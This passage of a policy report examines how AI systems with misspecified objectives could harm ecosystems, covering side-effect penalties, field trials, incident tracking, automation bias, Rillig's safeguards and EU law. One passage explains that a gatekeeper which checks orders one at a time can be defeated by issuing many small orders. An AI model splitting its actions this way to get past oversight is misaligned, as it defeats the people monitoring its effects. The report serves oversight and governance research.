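A side-effect penalty lowers a system's score for changing things that are not included in its objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a 2017 proposal by Armstrong and Levinstein to compare the world with the system to the world without it, and penalise large differences. The size of the penalty is hard to choose. In the earlier river valley example, the fields had 10 units of water and the river had 90, and the best split was 50 units each. If the program gains a point for each unit it moves to the fields and loses λ points for each unit the river loses, it moves all the water when λ is below 1 and none when λ is above 1.

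Squaring the river's loss before multiplying it by λ makes the penalty more gradual. The program then moves 1/(2λ) units, up to the 90 available. It moves the ideal 40 units if λ is 0.0125, but all 90 if λ is ten times smaller and only 4 if λ is ten times larger. Choosing λ well therefore requires much of the knowledge about the river's value that was missing from the original objective. The program also has to measure the river, so the penalty would not protect something nobody monitors.

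Hard limits on actions are simpler, but they can be too loose. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) simulates a fishery with r = 0.4 and caps the catch at one and a half times the maximum sustainable yield. A short-sighted program takes the full amount every year. In the example above, that would be 150 tonnes a year, which would wipe out the stock in year eight even if r really were 0.4. The survey also tries a fixed catch of half the maximum sustainable yield, and its fishery does not collapse. In the example, that rule would take 50 tonnes a year and give up half the sustainable catch. If r were really 0.2, even this smaller catch would leave no margin for a bad year.

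Limiting how fast catches can change can also delay the protection of a declining stock. The bluefin procedure normally allows catch limits to change by at most 25% every two years. If the catch had to fall by half, a limit of 100 tonnes could fall only to 75, then 56, then 42, so the full reduction would come four years after the first cut. The cap does not apply once the stock is below 7.7% of its unfished size. In the 2025 simulations, which used three-year periods, the same cap also delayed the return of fishing after a severe cut, even when the stock had recovered quickly. Managers have already raised the cap to 35% for 2027–2028, which allowed an additional 1,187 tonnes of large tuna.

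Risk-averse training aims to improve a system's worst results instead of its average. Suppose rule A catches 110 tonnes in 19 runs out of 20 and nothing in the twentieth, while rule B always catches 95. Rule A averages 104.5 tonnes overall but only 55 in the worst tenth of runs, so a program trained on that tenth would choose B and give up 9.5 tonnes a year on average. Risk-averse training helps only if the simulator includes the disasters. It brought no clear benefit to Quintero Ossa and colleagues' marine planner, whose simulated disturbances were mild.

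Cautious rules can also lower the risk to the fish while raising it for the fishing fleet. Six of the 16 bluefin rules made their most severe cuts while the stock was still at 15% or 20% of its unfished size. Drops in catch of more than 25% were more frequent under these six rules than under the other ten.

Developers can also stop optimising early. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell simulated a system that recommends content and affects four things people value, such as advertising income and the well-being of a community. They tried every objective that included two of the four. Total value rose at first, but in every case it ended lower than it began. In the river valley, stopping when the fields have 30 units instead of 50 keeps about 83% of the possible gain, so stopping too soon loses fairly little there. The right moment is hard to recognise because the program's own score keeps rising after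 true value starts to fall. Developers therefore need a separate measure, such as the patrol results that Handina and colleagues used to check their elephant model.

### Trials in the field

A field trial can reveal things that nobody put into a simulator. The safest way to start is to let the system make decisions without carrying them out, as in the Tasmanian trial of the Felixer. Next, a person can approve each action, as researchers did in the first reef trials of the starfish-control robot COTSbot. The system can then act alone at a few sites, with a written rule for when to stop. The first stage is cheap and harmless, but it cannot show how an ecosystem responds. The Tasmanian trial showed that the Felixer would target devils, but not how many devils would die or whether cat numbers would fall.

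Control sites, which are similar places without the system, help to separate its effects from those of other changes. Suppose monthly detections of cats fall from 100 to 40 where devices operate and from 100 to 70 at a control site during the same drought. The devices probably account for only 30 of the 60 fewer detections. A single pair of sites, as in the Sturt trial, is weak evidence because a fire or a new den at either site could produce the same difference.

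Managers also need a way to undo what the system does in a trial. They can switch off a device or restore an old catch limit within a day, but the ecosystem may take far longer to recover, and a local extinction may be permanent. A trial should therefore be small enough that its worst result is tolerable. However, a small trial may not reveal harm that appears only when a system operates everywhere, such as the loss of the last places where a species could take refuge. A trial of a less capable version may also not reveal the sudden changes in behaviour that Pan and colleagues saw in more capable agents.

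Slow damage is even harder to detect. In a three-year trial of the fixed catch in the table, the fleet would land the promised 100 tonnes every year, and would keep doing so for five years after the trial ended. The stock would fall by 10% in the first year, but an ordinary survey might not distinguish that from error. For bluefin, a shortage of newly hatched fish would take about seven years to show up in the main measure of abundance. A bluefin trial also could not have a control site, because a single stock ranges across the whole North Pacific.

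### Missing processes and missing goals

The twenty bluefin operating models were alike in important ways, so using twenty was less thorough than it sounds. All assumed that a spawning stock at a fifth of its unfished size still produces at least 91% of the usual number of young. They used two natural death rates for fish aged two and over, 0.193 and 0.25, which correspond to losing about 18% or 22% of the fish each year. None included anything like the surge in natural deaths among northern cod in the early 1990s.

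The scientists chose these models partly for their fit to past observations and discarded those that fit poorly. This is reasonable, but the forecast trap shows that a model with a poor fit can sometimes lead to better management. ISC warns that its results may no longer apply if the population behaves very differently than it has since 1983, or if fleets start catching fish of different sizes.

Models used on land have similar gaps. Since 1995, the United States has set duck-hunting limits using population models that leave out climate change, and Chapman and colleagues report that this omission is beginning to make the models less useful. An AI system trained in simulators with the same gap could pass every test in them and still fail as wetlands dry out.

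A test also cannot reveal damage to something it does not measure. Horseshoe crab catches in Delaware Bay, on the US east coast, rose during the 1990s, and the numbers of migrating shorebirds, some of which (such as red knots) eat the crabs' eggs, then fell steeply. An evaluation that scored only crabs and catches could have approved a harvest that left the birds too little food. Managers began to regulate the harvest after they noticed the birds' decline, and later proposals include both the crabs and red knots. The bluefin test has a similar gap because it measures only the tuna and the catch, and not the sharks and seabirds that tuna boats catch by accident.

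Managers know that real conditions can move outside those they tested. The August bluefin text lists signs of such "exceptional circumstances" to check every year, such as abundance measures outside the simulated range. But scientists may disagree about whether these circumstances have occurred. For Atlantic bluefin, a new method estimated the number of adults from how often sampled fish were close relatives. In 2025 the commission's scientists could not agree whether the result was far enough from their simulations to count as exceptional, according to ICCAT. They plan to update the operating models in 2028.

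## Can people and law catch a wrong objective in use?

Testing before use misses some wrong objectives, so people have to notice the damage once a system is running. Records of past accidents give some idea of how often they have. The best-known collection is the AI Incident Database, a crowd-sourced repository of media reports (Booth, 2026). By July 2026, its entries were numbered up to 1,618 (AI Incident Database, 2026).

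The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* scores AI incidents for ten kinds of harm, including environmental damage. In an undated summary, only one incident had scored above "negligible" for direct environmental damage. The summary does not name the incident, so readers cannot tell whether a malfunction, deliberate misuse or a wrong objective caused it.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a separate monitor, and one of its entries shows why a count of environmental incidents can mislead. OECD's *SpaceXAI Data Centers Cause Environmental Harm Through Unpermitted Gas Turbines* (2026) concerns 69 turbines that power data centres near Memphis, Tennessee. The turbines do pollute, but the pollution comes from supplying electricity, not from an AI system's decisions.

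Neither the tracker's summary nor the OECD entry links large-scale ecological damage to a misspecified objective. The clearest examples of such damage come from simulations, such as the extinctions under the land-buying planner. The documented harm from AI decisions in the field is small and comes mostly from recognition errors, such as the 11 wrong shots in Sturt.

### Why damage may go unrecorded

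A short list of incidents is weak evidence that little has gone wrong. According to a presentation on the website of NIST, the US standards institute, "most incidents of harm from AI are not reported". Ecological harm is probably reported less often than most, because it enters a database built from news stories only if someone notices the damage, traces it to a piece of software, and tells a journalist. If each of these steps happened 30% of the time, independently of the others, fewer than three cases in 100 would reach the database.

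People need measurements to notice a wrong objective, and an agency often doesn't monitor what its objective leaves out. The damage can also be slow, as it was under the fixed catch in the previous section, and the agency may have replaced the software by the time anyone sees the damage.

Tracing the damage is harder still. If a program had set the catch limits for northern cod, scientists would have to separate the program's effect from the cold water's and work out what a human manager would have done with the same surveys.

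The scores are rough. The tracker uses language models to read the reports, many of which are incomplete. Two experts separately scored ten incidents for MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), and their agreement on severity was 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Several language models agreed with the experts' final scores at least that well, but 0.31 is a low standard. Given this disagreement, the number of incidents above "negligible" could easily be somewhat higher or lower.

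### What a person's approval can catch

Agencies often rely on a person to approve what a system proposes. This works well when the mistake is visible in the proposal. A researcher who sees that the starfish robot has photographed a harmless animal can refuse the injection.

A wrong objective is hard to see because each decision may look reasonable on its own. Every plot the land-buying planner chose was a bargain, and the fault lay in the pattern of plots it rejected. Reviewing the 4,800 squares that the restoration planner in the Atlantic Forest picked would take 800 hours at ten minutes each, and would not cover the 11,576 squares it rejected.

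People also tend to accept a machine's answer, and some of the clearest measurements of this come from medicine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists graded breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. Radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct grade about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct only about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 45%.

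These results may not carry over directly to a fisheries agency or a parks service. A manager usually has weeks to consider a catch limit, which should help. But managers have less chance than radiologists to learn when to distrust the advice. A radiologist can often learn from later tests whether a scan showed cancer, while a manager may never find out what a different catch limit would have done.

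The way a system presents its advice can make a wrong objective harder to catch. Hausmann, Toivonen and Cortés-Capano argue in *A reflexive artificial intelligence governance for transformative change in sustainability* (2026) that AI systems often turn uncertain knowledge into confident recommendations, which hides what people disagree about. A map that shows one best set of reserves gives a reviewer less to question than three maps with different strengths.

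Reviewers may also lack information that never reached the system. In allAfrica's *AI in Nature Conservation* (2026), five conservation researchers point out that an ecologist who visits a site may learn from local people about plans to expand farming. An AI system can use only digitized information, and a reviewer who stays at a desk and reads its output has the same limitation.

### What a reviewer needs

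Reviewers, like testers, need a way to measure whether the true goal is being met that does not rely on the system under review. For a program that sets fishery catch limits, they could use a survey of the fish stock or a count of the seabirds that eat the same fish.

Even good measurements take time to show a trend. Suppose a fish stock shrinks by 5% a year and yearly surveys are typically off by about 20% in either direction. Managers would need about ten surveys to clearly distinguish the decline from survey error, and by then the stock would have shrunk by 37%. If the surveys were twice as precise, six would be enough, and the loss would be 23%. Better monitoring therefore limits the damage from any wrong objective, including one that nobody has thought of yet.

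The reviewer also needs the authority to stop the system. The scientists who found the error in the cod estimates could not lower the catch limit themselves. Hausmann and colleagues argue that good oversight includes the option to restrict an AI system, withdraw it or never use it. They illustrate this with an imagined case of a crowded protected area, so they do not test whether agencies would use the option.

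Contracts can weaken an agency's authority to stop using an AI system. IPUR's *Using AI to assess and manage environmental risk* (2025) reports that government agencies already use AI to detect illegal deforestation, respond to toxic spills and weigh up competing uses of land, and that outside vendors often supply the systems. An agency may find it hard to stop using a system if it cannot inspect the objective or would lose its data by ending the contract. Keeping an older method ready, such as a simple harvest rule, makes it easier to stop.

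Some systems, such as the machines that poison passing animals, act too fast for anyone to review each decision.

### Rillig's four safeguards

Rillig proposes checks for AI agents whose decisions could affect ecosystems, and thinks that some human oversight may always be necessary when an agent acts directly on an ecosystem. The earlier example of a program that divides a valley's water between fields and a river shows what each check could do.

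1. Developers specify no-go areas, which are things the agent must never do. In the valley, the agent might have to leave at least 20 units of water in the river.
2. They test in simulation, before use, whether the agent respects these limits.
3. While the agent is running, a gatekeeper checks its decisions. A separate program could block any order that would take the river below 20 units.
4. Auditors examine the agent's decisions afterwards.

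The first three checks can work even if the objective is wrong, as the 20-unit floor did in the earlier example. But they protect only what someone has thought to list. If nobody sets a limit on water temperature, the agent can pass every simulation and check while the river becomes too warm for trout.

A gatekeeper that checks orders one at a time can also miss their combined effect, so its limit has to apply to the total change. If it blocks only single orders that lower the river by more than 1%, the agent can still issue 100 orders of 1% each and lower the river by 63%.

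Audits have the best chance of revealing a wrong objective, if the auditors examine the river as well as the agent's records. Auditors who only compared the agent's decisions with its instructions would find that it had followed them. Audits also come after the damage, so they are better suited to reversible harm, such as the draining of a river that can refill, than to the loss of a species that lives nowhere else.

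Rillig adds that risk assessments should consider how agents affect one another. The agents on ten farms could each take an acceptable amount of water from the same river and together empty it.

Rillig identifies enforcement as the main problem, because competing companies in different countries build these agents. He wants IPBES, the intergovernmental body that assesses the state of biodiversity, to take up the issue, along with national and local organisations. IPBES can publish assessments but cannot inspect or fine companies. Governments can, and Rillig suggests that they use market access and financial incentives such as insurance. An insurer that had to pay for a dead river would have a financial reason to check what the agent was maximising.

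### What the EU AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act is the most detailed general law on AI, and most of its duties concern systems it classifies as high-risk. One high-risk category covers safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, in road traffic and in critical digital infrastructure.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, defines a safety component as one that protects people or property, or whose failure could endanger them. The definition does not include the environment. The amendment's introductory text also excludes systems that only optimise performance or make a service more efficient.

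Draft guidelines narrow the high-risk category further. According to a law firm's summary, McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a system qualifies only if the government has also designated the organisation using it as a "critical entity". The same software could therefore be high-risk at one water company and not at another.

The table combines examples from the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* with the likely position of systems like those in earlier sections.

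| System | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Pressure sensor in a drinking-water network | Yes, a Commission example |
| Prediction of sewage overflows that affect drinking water | Yes, a Commission example |
| Forecast of electricity demand | No, a Commission example |
| Prediction of sewage overflows that harm only fish | Probably not, since it protects no people or property |
| Program that divides a river's water to increase harvests | Probably not, since it only optimises |
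| Reserve planner, catch-limit program, tree-cover map or wildlife counter | Generally not, since none of these is a listed use |

Software that watches for poachers might count as high-risk under the separate law enforcement category, but that category exists to protect people's rights, not animals.

Machines that kill pests come under different rules. The July amendment moved machinery out of the Act's main requirements, and the Commission must write equivalent health and safety rules into machinery law by August 2028. These rules will probably do little for wildlife. If a poison-spraying machine sold in Europe mistook a pet cat for a feral one, it would damage someone's property, but poisoning a wild animal by mistake usually would not, because wild animals usually have no owner.

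Most of the high-risk rules are not yet in force. They were due to apply from August 2026, but the technical standards were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as water supply, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A system already on the market by then is exempt until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, which include most environmental agencies, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

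### Harm without a malfunction

The AI Act does mention the environment in its rules on reporting. It defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four outcomes:

- a person's death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights;
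- "serious harm to property or the environment".

The provider of a high-risk system, usually its developer, must report environmental harm within 15 days of learning about it. It must also investigate, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. These duties will have little practical effect before December 2027, when the rules that decide which systems are high-risk begin to apply.

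The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains how to judge whether environmental harm is serious. It draws on two EU laws, on environmental liability and environmental crime. The factors include the original condition of the place, the extent of the damage, how long it lasts and whether it is reversible. Judging these requires a survey from before the damage, which many places lack.

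This scheme is poorly suited to wrong objectives. The draft describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance, and a malfunction as a failure to perform as intended or as the provider's technical documents state. Its examples include misclassified inputs and sudden drops in accuracy. If a provider says its planning software will protect as much land as possible, and the software does so while species die out, the provider could argue that the software performed as stated and there is nothing to report.

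The draft might still cover harm from a system that worked as designed. It also lists "unexpected system behaviour", and few people would expect a conservation planner to increase extinctions. In addition, the draft aims to follow the OECD's definitions where possible. The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which the development or use of an AI system results in harm, which includes harm from a system that worked as designed. The final wording could settle the matter by stating that such harm counts.

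The draft also limits reporting to cases where people used the system for its intended purpose or misused it in a way the provider could reasonably have foreseen. The developer of a tree-cover map could argue that the map only predicts where trees can grow. Whether planting trees on a savanna was foreseeable misuse might then depend on how the developer had advertised the map.

Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. If an agent built on such a model damaged a wetland, the model's provider might have to report it, even though managing wetlands is not a high-risk use.

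### Environmental law that applies to any tool

Most environmental law applies whether a person or a program made the decision. Under the EU's Habitats Directive, authorities must assess any plan or project that is likely to have a significant effect on a protected site. They can normally approve it only once they are sure it will not damage the site. A separate directive on environmental impact assessment covers large projects such as dams. It also requires authorities to decide whether the first planting of forest on open land needs an assessment. A grassland planting scheme based on an AI map would have to go through the same process as one a forester drew by hand.

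Permits can control how a machine behaves. Pesticide law limits who may use a poison and where and how they may use it, and wildlife law forbids killing protected species without permission. When the state parks service required the Felixer to run on its cautious setting at Sturt, it regulated part of the machine's objective without relying on a law about AI.

Liability applies after the damage. The EU's Environmental Liability Directive requires an operator to prevent or repair serious damage to water, land, and protected species and habitats. For listed activities, such as using pesticides or taking water under a permit, the operator is liable even if it was not at fault. For other activities, it is liable only for damage to protected species and habitats, and only if it was at fault. The operator remains responsible when it uses a program, because the law applies to whoever runs the activity.

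### Whether existing law is enough

There is a good case for relying on these laws. They apply to what happens to the river or the species, so they are closer to the true goal than any rule about software. The officials who enforce them know the ecosystems, while a regulator of AI may not. A law that applied only to AI would also not cover the same mistakes when people make them without AI, such as governments' long habit of putting reserves on remote land.

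Environmental law has gaps where a wrong objective is most likely to do harm. A permit usually covers one activity at one place, so a system that makes thousands of small lawful decisions may never need a new one. Neither impact assessment nor the liability directive offers much protection against overfishing, because setting a catch limit is not a construction project and a commercial fish stock is often not a protected species. Governments rely on fisheries law to prevent overfishing.

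Some laws also set proxy targets. EU fisheries law aims to keep stocks above the level that can produce the maximum sustainable yield, but a program could meet that target and still leave too few fish for seabirds, causing them to starve.

To hold an operator liable, someone has to show that it caused the damage, and often that it was careless. EU countries may also let an operator avoid the cost of repairs if it was not at fault and scientific knowledge at the time gave no reason to expect the damage. An agency that had tested its program in good simulators might therefore have a strong defence for the kind of harm that the simulators left out.

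Environmental officials may not be able to see the program's objective. They can measure a falling river, but without the program's reward and a record of its decisions, they may blame a drought for a drop the program caused. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep technical documents and logs that would help officials find the cause, but most environmental systems fall outside that category.

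Officials could close part of this gap through the permits they already issue. A water permit could require the operator to disclose what its software maximises, keep records of each decision, and pay for an independent survey of something the objective leaves out, such as fish. These requirements would apply equally to a simple formula, so nobody would have to decide whether the software counted as AI. One risk to this approach, described by allAfrica, is that chatbots offer a tempting shortcut for writing environmental impact assessments. If the same kind of system both proposed a project and wrote its assessment, the assessment could leave out the same things as the proposal.
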